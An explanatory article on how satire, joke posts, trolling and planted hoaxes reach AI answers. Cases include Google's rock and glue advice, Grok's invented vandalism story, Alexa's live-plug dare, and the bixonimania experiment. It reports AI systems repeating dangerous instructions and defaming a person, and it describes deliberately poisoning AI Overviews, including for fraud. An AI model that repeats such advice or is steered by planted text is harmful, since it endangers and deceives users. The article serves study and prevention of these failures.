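# Jokes, satire and trolling as a source of harmful literal advice from AI systems

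## What non-literal text is and how it reaches an AI system's answers

The Journal (2024) reported that in May 2024 Google's search page answered a question about eating rocks by advising people to eat "at least one small rock per day", and credited the advice to geologists at UC Berkeley. The advice came from an article in *The Onion*, an American satirical newspaper. A software company had copied the article onto its own website.

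The answer appeared in an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results. Google produces these summaries with a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Language models also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Much of the text they work from is non-literal, which means its author does not mean the words as written. People joke, mock, exaggerate and play pranks online, mostly for an audience that understands the intent. An AI system that repeats such text as sincere guidance gives its user an instruction that nobody meant, and the user may follow it. The problem continued after those early Google answers. When the BBC and 22 other public broadcasters tested chatbots on their own news content, the chatbots often failed to distinguish satire from regular news, according to TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots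 still get news wrong 45% of the time*.

### Kinds of non-literal text

The kinds of non-literal text differ in what the author wants the reader to conclude and in the cues that come with them. A cue is any sign that a text is not serious, such as where it was published, its date, its tone or the replies to it.

| Kind | What the author is doing | Usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Satire | Inventing or exaggerating, often in the form of news, to ridicule and not to deceive | The publication's name, a disclaimer, absurd details |
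| Sarcasm | Saying something while meaning roughly the opposite, usually to mock | Tone of voice, a tag such as "/s", the remark it replies to |
| Joke answer | Giving a real question a deliberately useless reply, to amuse other readers | The habits of the forum, the other replies |
| Trolling | Posting false or provocative content to amuse oneself or to fool or upset others | The poster's history, reactions from people who know the game |
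| Hoax | Presenting a fabrication as real, as a prank, a test or a fraud | None, if the author has done the job well |

Poulsen, Bond and Garrett (2023), in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, cite a typology that orders misinformation by intent to deceive, with satire at one end and harmful fabrication at the other. Cues that a text isn't literal tend to become fewer toward the fabrication end, because a satirist needs some readers to see the joke and a hoaxer needs some to believe the story. Trolls can fall anywhere in between, since they often enjoy fooling some readers while others watch.

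In practice the names overlap. In *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) asked Twitter users to supply one of their own sarcastic tweets and explain it. A linguist then sorted the 777 tweets that passed the checks, and labelled only 324 as sarcasm in the narrow sense, meaning that they contradicted the facts and criticised someone. Another 245 were labelled irony and 82 satire. The exact label matters less for keeping bad advice out of an answer than whether the author meant the text literally.

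### Why the words alone do not settle intent

In 2005 Nathan Poe, a member of a Christian web forum, joined an argument about creationism and remarked that without "a winking smiley or other blatant display of humor" any parody of a creationist would fool somebody. Internet users now call this Poe's law. Aikin (2012), in *Poe's Law, group polarization, and argumentative failure in religious and political discourse*, separates three versions of it:

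- People will keep mistaking some parodies of religious extremism for sincere statements. Aikin regards this as close to a truism about indirect speech.
- For every such parody on the web, there is a sincere page at least as extreme.
- If a parody carries no overt cue, nothing in its content can distinguish it from a sincere page.

Aikin aims to clarify these claims and does not argue that they are true. But the third describes an AI system's position fairly well, because it applies only once the cues are gone. Aikin also notes that listeners assume a speaker is sincere unless the speaker marks a remark as sarcastic. A reader who knows that rocks are not food doesn't need the marking, but readers do need it when they lack the relevant knowledge or when sincere advice on the same subject sounds just as odd.

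Deadpan writers make this harder on purpose. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2020) describes satirical news as borrowing the formal style of real news and contrasting it with a ridiculous story. The copied rock article, ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), has a dateline, a named doctor and a recommended serving. Only the content is comic, such as the tip to hide rocks in peanut butter. Poulsen and colleagues point out that written satire has fewer markers of humour than other forms. A satirical video, for example, often has an audience laughing at the punchline.

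Oprea and Magdy could measure how well people recognize sarcasm from text alone because the people who wrote the tweets in their collection had labeled them. They showed part of the collection to three outside readers per tweet, matched for country and gender, and took the majority view. The readers missed 30% of the sarcastic tweets, and 45% of the tweets they judged sarcastic were not meant that way. Oprea and Magdy also examined an older collection whose builders had removed tags such as #sarcasm before asking people to judge the tweets. Of 831 tweets that had carried a tag, the judges called 486, or 58%, not sarcastic. Some of those judgments were probably right, since a person can use the tag while complaining about sarcasm, but the figure still suggests how much one small cue can help readers recognize sarcasm.

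Readers also differ in how much evidence they need before they call a text sarcastic. In *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a collection of 436 Yoruba texts, one annotator marked 31% as sarcastic, another 41% and a third 46%. All three later reported noticing the same signs, but they had applied different thresholds.

### Two routes into an answer

The first route is training. A model reads passages from an enormous collection of text, the training data, and predicts each next piece of text. It then adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual text a little more likely. The trained model retains the parameters but not the documents. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, describe models as "often oblivious to the source(s)" of what they have learned, and blame standard training practice, which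 neglects attribution. They put an identifier into each document of an artificial collection of biographies, then trained a model to cite the identifier along with its answer. The model did this reasonably well even for documents it had not practised citing. However, the documents were short, uniform and fictitious, unlike the varied text of the open web.

Losing the source matters because a model can state what it absorbed as plain fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) found that when a small model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it nearly always named the prompt as the source, while models trained on documents containing such a fact mostly presented it as their own knowledge. Models may disregard even a cue inside the text. In *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), models trained on documents that flagged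 a claim as false came to treat it as true. Some cues may work better than others. An informal follow-up, *gabeorosan's Shortform*, reported that a flat denial did little but that crediting the document to a known fiction writer significantly weakened the effect.

The second route is retrieval, in which the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from. AI Overviews work this way and link to their sources. The source is therefore still known when the system answers, though the system may not use that information. Google's *AI Overviews*, a post explaining the May 2024 errors, describes the rock question as a data void, a question on which little serious material exists, so a joke may be the best match. Hardly anyone had asked it before. The post attributes other answers, including one that recommended glue for pizza, to "sarcastic or troll-y"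 forum posts. Forums are the main source of user-generated content, meaning posts, comments and reviews by the public, and Google values them for first-hand experience that is hard to find elsewhere.

Search ranking does not account for sincerity unless someone designs it to. *Emotional RAG LLMs* (2024) added about a million sarcastic passages to a search collection. These passages made up 4.5% of the collection but ranked first in 9.7% to 16.2% of searches, depending on the search method.

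### One joke on both routes

In an invented example, someone on a forum called Terrible Home Advice asks how to stop a smoke alarm from chirping. A stranger replies, "Take the battery out. Mine hasn't made a sound since the fire." Other members then offer condolences for the house. The forum's name, the second sentence of the reply, and the condolences all show that the advice is a joke.

The forum's name may be lost when training data is collected, because programs that collect web pages often keep the main text and drop the banner and menus around it. The condolences are lost too if the program stores each post separately. The second sentence is probably kept, and the model learns from it, but the model also learns that "take the battery out" is a likely continuation of a question about a chirping alarm. That advice is consistent with many sincere posts, because removing the old battery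 is the first step in replacing it. Post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer well, then gives the model an even, helpful tone. If the joke has any influence when a user later asks about an alarm, it appears as a short instruction to remove the battery, with no mention of a fire and no link. One joke among thousands of serious posts would rarely have that much influence, but a joke copied all over the web is more likely to.

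A retrieval system keeps the forum's name for longer than training does. It finds the thread because the thread's words match the question, and it stores the address. It then cuts the page into passages and gives the model the one that fits best. This removes the condolences and, depending on where the page is cut, may remove the second sentence too. The model writes that removing the battery will stop the noise and attaches a link. Anyone who follows the link sees the forum's name at once. The operator can fix the problem the same day by blocking the page, which wouldn't work if the model had learned the advice in training.

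Copying can undo even this advantage. Google got the rock article from the website of ResFrac, which makes software for geological work and had posted the piece because the photograph showed one of its advisers. The system still had a web address for the article, but one that suggested expertise in geology.

### Recognising, noticing and keeping out

Software developer Simon Willison reacted to the rock and glue answers by calling gullibility "a fundamental trait of all LLMs", or large language models (Willison, in *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*). That is too broad to be of much use, because it treats three abilities as one when a system can have some of them without the others.

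*Recognising a joke when asked.* The best current models do very well when someone gives them a text and asks whether it is satire, or what the satire is about. Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026), in *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, had models explain articles from an Australian satirical site, and two versions of GPT-5.6 scored between 4.9 and 5.0 out of 5. Given the same plain prompt, four small open models scored between 2.0 and 2.8 and often restated the invented events as fact. Another AI model did the scoring, and human raters agreed poorly with one another on the quality of explanations, so small differences mean little, but this gap is large. The models also had a hint, because a request to explain an article's satire implies that the article is satirical.

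A model may have to notice non-literal text unprompted, as when a user asks about smoke alarms and nobody mentions jokes. *Emotional RAG LLMs* gives a rough measure of how much it helps to tell models to read for intent. When a sarcastic, factually distorted passage came before the correct one, models answered 41.4% of questions correctly under an ordinary prompt and 45.5% when told to read for intent. When the sarcastic passage came after the correct one, the figures were 45.5% and 51.3%. The models had some ability that they did not use until told to, though the gain was modest and these were 2024 models.

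A system can notice a joke and still repeat it in an answer. *He Set Out to Fool* (eDiscovery Today, 2026) describes chatbots that repeated a journalist's made-up article about his own hot-dog-eating prowess, sometimes adding that it might be a joke. A system can also keep a joke from users without any model having understood it. After AI Overviews repeated satirical advice to eat rocks, Google limited the use of user-generated content in answers that could mislead and stopped showing AI Overviews for some kinds of question. Systems that take actions must also avoid acting on jokes, and *Sarc7* (2025) raises the case of an AI collaborator that executes a sarcastic command.

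A high score on the first ability is therefore weak evidence about the third, which is the one that protects the user.

### How often people believe satire

People make the same mistake, and surveys by Poulsen and colleagues give some idea how often. They questioned a panel every two weeks for six months in 2019. Their analysis covers 480 Americans and 120 false political claims that had spread widely on Facebook, 48 of them from satirical articles. On average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true", with a range from under 3% to about 16%. The average for false claims from other sources was 9%.

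That 7% includes some insincere answers from people who say they believe a claim because it flatters their party. In a similar study by the same group, about 4% endorsed falsehoods that the researchers had made up and that nobody could have read anywhere. An average of 7% is not far above that, so the stronger evidence comes from individual claims. For example, one in five Republicans was certain that the Democratic congresswoman Ilhan Omar had made a remark invented by the Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site.

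*Too many people think satirical news is real*, an earlier Ohio State News article by the same team, breaks the results down by party. At least 15% of Republicans confidently believed 8 of the 23 falsehoods from the Babylon Bee, and almost one in eight Democrats was certain of a claim from *The Onion*. These numbers come from the same panel, so they are not independent confirmation.

Participants in the survey saw only one-sentence summaries of the satirical articles, with no source, picture or joke, and the researchers concede that this may have inflated belief. The survey is therefore a reasonable baseline for a model that receives a claim without its satirical cues, but a poor one for a model that has the whole article and its web address. In separate work, the team found that labelling a post as satire made people less likely to believe or share it. Given what Mayne and colleagues found,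 a label in training data may not have the same effect on a model.

### Invented facts and honest mistakes

Two other kinds of error look the same to a user. One, often called a hallucination, is a statement the model produces that no source contains. In the broadcasters' tests, 12% of the direct quotations in chatbots' answers were inaccurate, and the chatbots sometimes made up quotations entirely, according to Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*. The other is sincere but wrong advice, such as a home remedy that its author believes in.

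Invented facts, jokes and sincere bad advice have to be caught in different ways. Comparing an answer with its cited page can expose an invented fact, but not a joke, since the page does contain the advice. Google made a similar distinction when it wrote that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate and more often go wrong by misreading a query or a nuance of language, or because good material is lacking. The company had an interest in that description, but it is accurate for the rock answer. Sincere bad advice also comes from a real page, and because its author meant it, only knowledge of the subject will catch it. Readers can also catch a joke by checking its source, since even someone who knows nothing about smoke alarms can find the original post and see what kind of forum it came from.

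## Tracing a harmful answer back to the joke behind it

Finding the original post is one step in a longer investigation. Anyone who wants to show that a joke caused a bad answer, or to stop it from happening again, can work in this order:

1. Confirm that the system really gave the answer.
2. Find the text behind it. An odd phrase or an exact quantity in the answer is usually the best thing to search for.
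3. Decide whether the text arrived through retrieval or through training.
4. Name the cue that would have warned a reader, and work out where it was lost.
5. Rate the harm that could follow if someone believed the answer.

Checking that a screenshot is real before looking for the source saves work, because a faked answer has no source to find. Investigators then need to see the source before they can tell which cue to the joke went missing. How the joke reached the answer also determines whether blocking a page will be enough.

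### Confirming that the answer was real

When AI Overviews reached all US users in May 2024, people shared screenshots of absurd answers on social media, and some of the screenshots were fake. Google said that people had faked dangerous results about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, and that "those AI Overviews never appeared."

News outlets had already repeated at least one answer of this type. The New Daily (2024) reported that users had received advice to treat depression by jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge, and Quartz described the same answer as a viral case. Google's post does not mention the bridge, but the answer fits the post's description of faked answers about depression. It does not belong on a list of real failures without better evidence that it was real.

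Google had an obvious interest in denying its worst answers, but its denial is fairly credible because it admitted to the embarrassing rock and glue answers in the same post.

An outsider can repeat the search, but the result is informative only if the answer reappears. AI Overviews change constantly, as NBC News' *Glue on pizza?* pointed out, and Google may withdraw an answer within hours of hearing about it. A Google spokesperson quoted in Landymore's *The Reason That Google's AI Suggests Using Glue on Pizza* grouped together examples that were "doctored or that we couldn't reproduce", but an example that Google couldn't reproduce may have been real the day before. People who run their own system can avoid this problem by saving each question and answer with the retrieved passages.

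### The glue answer

Someone searched Google for "cheese not sticking to pizza". One of the remedies in the AI Overview was to add about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue to the sauce to make it tackier.

404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* reported that internet users matched the quantity to a comment posted on the discussion site Reddit 11 years earlier. Landymore reports that the thread was titled "My cheese slides off the pizza too easily" and that the glue comment had only eight upvotes at the time. The title is close to the search, which helps explain why the system found the thread. The top comment blamed too much sauce, which Landymore considers the real answer.

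Fortune (2024) called the comment "seemingly" a joke, and Landymore called it almost certainly one. Neither quotes the person who wrote it, so the judgement rests on the advice and an obscene username. That is enough here because it is hard to imagine a sincere cook recommending glue, but it wouldn't be for a comment recommending a strange dose of a common medicine.

Whether the comment came through retrieval or training is less obvious. 404 Media and Landymore both connected the answer with Google's $60 million deal to license Reddit's content, and Landymore blamed the practice of training models on whatever the internet contains. The deal shows that Google could train on Reddit posts, but not that a model had learned this comment. Google says AI Overviews show only information that top search results support, which points to retrieval. Retrieval also fits the evidence better, because the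 answer repeated an exact quantity from an obscure comment, and a model is unlikely to remember a detail like that unless it has seen many copies.

The lost cues were the username, the low score and the better reply above the joke, all of which were on the original page. The score is the weakest cue, since plenty of good advice on Reddit also has eight upvotes.

### The rock answer

The rock answer was easier to trace. The A.V. Club's *Google's AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* noted that the answer's wording came almost unchanged from a 2021 *Onion* headline. The AI Overview linked to the copy on ResFrac's website, which is strong evidence that the system retrieved it, although ResFrac described the episode as a case study in how companies train language models.

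When ResFrac copied the article, three years before the AI Overview existed, it left out the most important cue that the text was a joke, which was the name of the publication. *The Onion* is named only in a note that the company added in May 2024 to welcome its "AI visitors". A person could still have found the original in one click, through a link inviting visitors to read the full article.

The system then dropped other cues that the copy had kept. The passage gives a five-pound cobblestone as the largest serving, and it ends with a warning from geologists after several Americans went to hospital for trying to eat boulders. The answer contained only the recommendation. Another version kept even less of the joke. Roytburg (2024) writes in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* that a reporter who asked about rocks was told that "the right rocks" contain minerals important for health.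 Searching for that wording would probably not lead anyone to *The Onion*, which is a weakness of tracing answers by their phrasing.

A case from June 2025 suggests that AI systems can miss a joke even when the satirical publisher's name is attached. Janel Comeau had written an article for *The Beaverton*, a Canadian satirical publication, about a new and "more annoying" time zone for Cape Breton, an island in Nova Scotia. Daily Hive reports that Google and Meta AI both cited her article when asked whether the island had its own time zone. Olson (2025), in *Cape Breton Island "time zone"*, quotes Comeau as saying that both put the island 12 minutes ahead of the mainland. Both systems used the satirical publisher's own page, not a copy on a respectable site, much as Google's Gemini chatbot did with a comedy segment from Radio France.

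### When the source is a warning

Google responded to the glue answer partly by turning off AI Overviews for the searches that had produced it. In June 2024 a developer named Colin McMillen got the advice again with a different search, "how much glue to add to pizza". 9to5Google reports that the AI Overview now drew on news articles about the first mistake. The technology site The Verge got the same result from that search, and also got the quantity in a featured snippet, an older Google feature that shows an extract from a web page above the other results. Roytburg says the AI Overview cited a Business Insider article. By the next day 9to5Google could no longer produce the answer, and neither could Fortune's reporters.

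The journalists meant what they wrote, so their articles were not the kind that a satire filter is meant to remove. They had quoted the glue advice to explain that it was wrong, but the AI Overview repeated the quantity without the explanation. The search also contributed to the error, because asking how much glue to add assumes that some should be added. A system that accepts this assumption has to supply a number, and by June many news sites had published one. Roytburg calls this a feedback loop, in which each new article about the mistake makes it easier to repeat.

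An older incident involved the same kind of loss but no joke. In December 2021 a 10-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. BBC's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live plug with penny* reports that the assistant told her to push a phone charger halfway into a wall outlet and touch a penny to the exposed prongs. Alexa said it had found the challenge on the web. Hypebae (2021) traced the instruction to an article on Our Community Now, a Colorado website, that urged parents to stop their children from trying it.

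The "penny challenge" was a real dare that had spread on TikTok about a year earlier, and the article about it was sincere. Alexa read out the article's description of the dare but left out its warning. Amazon changed the assistant after the girl's mother described the incident on Twitter.

A test of whether the author was joking would not have prevented the Alexa incident, which people often list alongside the glue answer, because Alexa's source was a warning. When a system extracts an instruction from a warning, it also has to keep the information that the writer advised against following it.

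### A correction that did not reach the copies

Ben Black runs Cwmbran Life, a community news site for the Welsh town of Cwmbran, and from 2018 he published a made-up story there every 1 April. His 2020 story was that the town had won a Guinness World Record for its roundabouts. In the story (Cwmbran Life, 2020), Cwmbran had 33 roundabouts in 12 square kilometres, or 2.75 per square kilometre, and had taken the title from Milton Keynes, an English town with 1.46. Both divisions are correct, so checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the story. Most of the comedy is in quotes from a resident, who says his head was spinning and proposes a rap verse about the record.

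In 2025 Black looked up his old stories and found an AI Overview that said Cwmbran reportedly had the world's highest concentration of roundabouts. The BBC's *Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news* includes his screenshot. Google told the BBC it was looking into the matter.

Several pages could have supplied the claim. Black said that a larger national news site, which the BBC does not name, had picked up the story by the day after he published it, and that he tried and failed to have it taken down. The American news agency UPI ran its own version, *Welsh town captured Guinness record for traffic roundabouts* (Hooper, 2020), on 1 April 2020. It credits Cwmbran Life and keeps the resident's remark about driving in circles, but leaves out the rap verse and has no note about April Fools' Day. Silicon UK's *Google AI Presents April Fool's Joke As True* reports that another 2020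 version was still on Yahoo News UK. Black's screenshot shows an article from LearnDrive, a website about learning to drive, beneath the AI Overview. That makes retrieval likely but does not establish which page the system relied on.

The original now opens with a note that it was an April Fools' story. The BBC says Black marked it as a prank on the afternoon of 1 April 2020, while Silicon UK says he did so only after finding the AI Overview. The BBC's version is more likely, because it quotes Black as saying he changed the story the same day, and Cwmbran Life dates the story 1 April and 18 April 2020, the second of which appears to be the last edit. If the BBC is right, the correction had been in place for about five years when he found the AI Overview, but only on the original page.

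Hooper's article did keep one cue, its date. A system could treat odd stories from 1 April with extra suspicion, although news agencies also publish plenty of odd but true stories that day. The word "reportedly" in the AI Overview was little help to readers, because it showed that someone else had made the claim but not that the claim began as a prank.

### Basketball slang as a crime report

On 16 April 2024 the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots for the Golden State Warriors against the Sacramento Kings. Basketball fans call a badly missed shot a brick, and X users joked that Thompson had been throwing bricks. Grok, the chatbot built into X, turned the jokes into a news item. PC Gamer's *Twitter users have been confusing Elon Musk's Grok AI with fake news* gives the headline as "Klay Thompson Accused in Bizarre Brick-Vandalism Spree". Grok's item accused him of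 damaging homes in Sacramento and reached number five on X's trending list, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot turns viral X jokes into fake news* (2024).

Grok could not have learned about the game in training, because users had written the posts only hours before. The system must have supplied the posts to the model to summarize.

The exact source is harder to identify. Two public registers of AI failures, OECD's *Grok AI Spreads False Vandalism Accusation Against NBA Star Klay Thompson* (2024) and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1183* (2025), both attribute the story to slang that Grok misread. Know Your Meme's *Twitter's AI-powered 'Trending' Tab Thinks Warriors Player Klay Thompson Went On Literal* (2024) instead points to joke text about Thompson that users copied and reposted after the game. If Grok worked from that text, it summarised a parody as well as misunderstanding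 a word. Many accounts had posted the parody, and that kind of repetition can look like separate witnesses reporting the same event.

The Decoder says that Grok also made up details, including broken windows and an official investigation. Some of these could have come from the joke text, so anyone tracing the error would have to compare Grok's answer with that text before concluding that Grok invented them.

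Grok had made similar mistakes before. The Decoder describes one headline about experts puzzled by the sun's "unusual behavior", which Grok had assembled from jokes about a solar eclipse. It also describes Grok treating jokes about New York's mayor sending police officers to shoot an earthquake as fact. A disclaimer under Grok's reports described it as an early feature, but readers could not tell from such a general notice which reports had started as jokes.

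### Sincere testimony about heroin

In October 2025 a healthcare worker was reading a Reddit forum for family medicine when the site's AI tool, Reddit Answers, offered related material on managing pain without opioids. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reports that the tool suggested kratom, a plant extract that US regulators link to liver damage, seizures and addiction. The worker then asked whether heroin had any medical uses.

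Futurism's *Reddit's AI Suggests That People Suffering Chronic Pain Try Opioids* reproduces the reply, which described the use of heroin and other strong narcotics for pain as controversial and subject to strict rules. The reply then quoted a user's comment, "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances," and added that the user also said heroin had led to addiction.

That comment is almost certainly sincere. The writer uses "ironically" to describe a situation in which a drug known for killing people seemed to have kept the writer alive, not to signal that they mean the opposite. The mention of addiction also makes a joke less likely, because someone praising heroin to be funny would have little reason to include it. The worker, whose account appears in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* (2025), also took the linked post as sincere. According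 to the worker, its writer claimed that heroin controlled their chronic pain and encouraged others to give up their prescribed medicines for it.

The heroin answer is not evidence that Reddit Answers mishandles sarcasm, because a perfect sarcasm detector would have let the source comment through. A crude one might have removed it for the wrong reason, because it contains the word "ironically". Engadget's *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin* doubted that the tool could handle snark and sarcasm, which may be true, but the tool failed here because it treated one person's experience as relevant to a medical question. It did keep the attribution and a mention of addiction, while the glue and rock answers had nothing equivalent. Reddit stopped showing these related answers on sensitive topics in response.

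### Horror fiction as fact in 2026

The problem persisted into June 2026, when The Next Web's *Google's AI is confidently telling people that horror fan-fiction monsters are real* described tests by Futurism on the SCP Foundation, a collaborative fiction project whose entries imitate dry research files about monsters and strange objects. In at least 20 searches, AI Overviews presented the project's inventions as real. One was a human head that walks along the seabed like a crab. Another was a toaster that makes people refer to it in the first person, and the AI Overview about it was written as if by the toaster.

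These stories are fiction rather than satire, but the cue that they weren't true was lost in a similar way. The project's website states plainly that its contents are invented. WinBuzzer's *Google AI Overviews State Some Fiction-Content as Facts* (2026) points out that an ordinary results page shows a site's name, the page title and the neighbouring links, whereas an AI Overview compresses everything into one piece of prose. Few of the answers called the subject fictional, though some contained words such as "lore", which might alert a reader who already knew the project.

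According to the same report, AI Mode, Google's separate chat-like search tool, correctly labelled the walking head as fiction, which the AI Overviews had failed to do. This suggests that the failure was not due only to limits in what Google's models could recognise. When the site Digital Trends later tried the searches again, some of the AI Overviews also used the word "fictional". Google may have fixed part of the problem, or the answers may just have varied.

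### How much harm followed

The possible harm depends on how bad the result would be and how likely anyone is to act on the answer. The table below shows how bad the result would be, alongside what people have reported.

| Answer | What the source was | Worst likely result of believing it | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glue in pizza sauce | Joke comment | Illness, especially with the wrong glue | None |
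| A rock every day | Satire | Broken teeth, choking or a blocked gut | None |
| Cwmbran's roundabout record | April Fools' story | A false belief about a town | The author says he will write no more of them |
| Klay Thompson's vandalism | Slang and joke posts | Damage to a person's reputation | The OECD register lists reputational harm |
| The penny challenge | Sincere warning | Electric shock or fire | None, and the girl's mother intervened |
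| Kratom and heroin for pain | Sincere testimony | Addiction, overdose or stopping needed medicine | None |
| SCP monsters | Fiction | A frightened or misinformed reader | None |

The answers most likely to hurt someone came from sincere text. Eating rocks is dangerous too, but most adults would reject that advice, whereas a person in chronic pain might well try kratom, and a child might try a dare. Likewise, a joke that sounds like ordinary advice, such as one about a smoke alarm or a medicine, is a greater risk than an absurd one.

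None of the reports on these cases describes a physical injury to anyone who followed a joke repeated by an AI system. Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider journalist, made the glue pizza and ate some of it, but she did so deliberately, knowing where the recipe came from. In the Alexa case, Kristin Livdahl shouted "No, Alexa, no!" and later wrote that her daughter was too smart to have tried what Alexa suggested. The healthcare worker who complained about Reddit Answers predicted that people would be harmed but did not describe anyone who had been.

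That record is thin. It consists of news reports, company statements and the two register entries on Grok, and includes no hospital records, calls to poison centres or court files. An injured person might never mention the AI answer, and a doctor would have little reason to trace it to an old forum post. Funny answers are also more likely to be reported, because people share them. An answer built on a plausible joke would attract less attention, and the person who followed it might never learn that it came from a joke. The absence of a known injury is therefore stronger evidence about the absurd answers than about the plausible ones.

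The clearest losses came from deliberate deception. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports FBI allegations that an Oregon man manipulated AI Overviews to present him as a professional football player, which helped him and a partner take $1.3 million from dozens of women.

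## Hoaxes and pranks planted on purpose

According to the FBI, the Oregon man set out to make Google repeat something false. The people who wrote the glue comment and the rock article were joking for other readers, and an AI system drew on their words years later. Someone who plants a text for an AI system to repeat may choose how often the claim appears, where it appears and how many cues show that it is false. A researcher testing AI systems may leave a dozen cues, partly to protect readers, while a fraudster will leave none.

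People tend to trust a claim more when they find it in several places, but one person may have planted it in all of them.

### A made-up eye disease

In spring 2024 the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at Sweden's University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, which supposedly gave people sore eyes and darkened eyelids if they spent too long in front of screens. Osmanovic Thunström had been teaching medical and psychology students where language models get their data, and she wanted an example they could follow from its first mention on the web to a chatbot's answer. Feltman interviewed her about the experiment for Scientific American's podcast in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*.

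The team began in March 2024 with a post on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints (papers put online before peer review) followed. The first, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024), *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania*, appeared under invented names on 26 April. The second appeared in May and described a supposed randomised controlled trial.

A careful reader would have seen that the preprints were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". His university and the Californian city where it is supposedly located do not exist. The ending "-mania" is used in psychiatry, so a doctor would find it odd in the name of an eyelid disorder. The acknowledgements thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her lab aboard the USS Enterprise, and the listed funder was a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*.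 At least one of the papers also contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up," according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in Nature.

Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman she had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out. But in April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit the disease. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and others were to questions about eyelids darkened by blue light.

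Osmanovic Thunström explains the experiment mainly as a lesson about training data, but developers usually finish collecting that data months before they release a model. A chatbot that described the disease in April, a few weeks after the first blog post, almost certainly found it through a web search or went along with what the user had suggested. Answers from 2025 could also have come from training data. Training is a risk too, since NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reports that misinformation in as little as 0.001% of a model's training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm.

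The first preprint went online four days before the end of April, so some of the April answers may have relied on the blog posts alone. Those answers therefore don't establish the common claim that chatbots read "this entire paper is made up" and ignored it. That may have happened later, though a system could also have seen a preprint's title and summary without reaching the acknowledgements.

The published evidence that chatbots diagnosed people with bixonimania consists of individual answers. It does not support the popular claim that ChatGPT diagnosed millions of people, or the figure of thousands in the headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*. In Osmanovic Thunström's account of her own tests, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies when she described red eyelids. It suggested bixonimania only after the conversation had ruled out likelier causes and turned to long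 hours in front of a screen. The "millions" may be a garbled version of the number of people who ask chatbots for medical advice, which Feltman mentions in her introduction.

### From a preprint into a medical journal

Some doctors also believed the disease was real. Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra examined 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes at a hospital in the Indian state of Haryana. Their paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus in November 2024. One sentence describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and cites the made-up trial.

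The rest of the article concerns real patients. Those with mild dark circles reported about 3.1 hours of screen time on average, compared with 6.6 hours for those with severe ones. The citation may have looked useful because a fake disease supposedly caused by screens would help to explain that difference. Anyone who opened the preprint would have seen the jokes, and even its title in the reference list ends with "An RCT with an r-BS design". According to aicentral, Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers are using AI tools to compile their citations.

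The journal article is more convincing than the original preprint because it repeats the claim without mentioning Starfleet Academy or Sideshow Bob. The rock article became more convincing in the same way when it appeared on a company's website. Osmanovic Thunström says the citation made language models more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she does not describe comparing answers from before and after the article came out.

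Cureus retracted the article on 30 March 2026. Chris Stokel-Walker's report in Nature made the experiment widely known on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the April 2024 preprint for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The second preprint is also no longer online.

Several AI systems gave corrected answers after the Nature report. By then a search for the disease would have turned up articles explaining the hoax, so the corrections are weak evidence that the same systems would recognise another invented disease.

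The team had consulted doctors and patients beforehand to try to limit the harm, and the condition they chose was mild. The main medical risk was probably that someone would blame a screen for a symptom that had another cause. Someone with worse intentions could choose a more serious disease and leave out the jokes.

### False advice in a doctor's style

The bixonimania preprints had the form of medical papers, which raises the question of whether a clinical style makes a model more likely to accept a false claim. The largest test so far is by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, who published it in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three kinds of text they used:

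- Real hospital discharge notes, which summarise a patient's stay and later care. Two physicians added one false recommendation to each note.
- 140 posts containing common health myths, which physicians picked from more than 760 posts on two public forums.
- Short invented cases, which physicians wrote and checked. There were 300 of these, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the hospital group where much of the team works.

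The researchers asked language models whether each text contained false medical information. They repeated the question with ten kinds of faulty argument attached, such as that a claim must be right because many people believe it. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that they tested 20 models with more than 3.4 million prompts in all. Mount Sinai's press release gives smaller numbers, nine models and over a million prompts, without explaining the difference.

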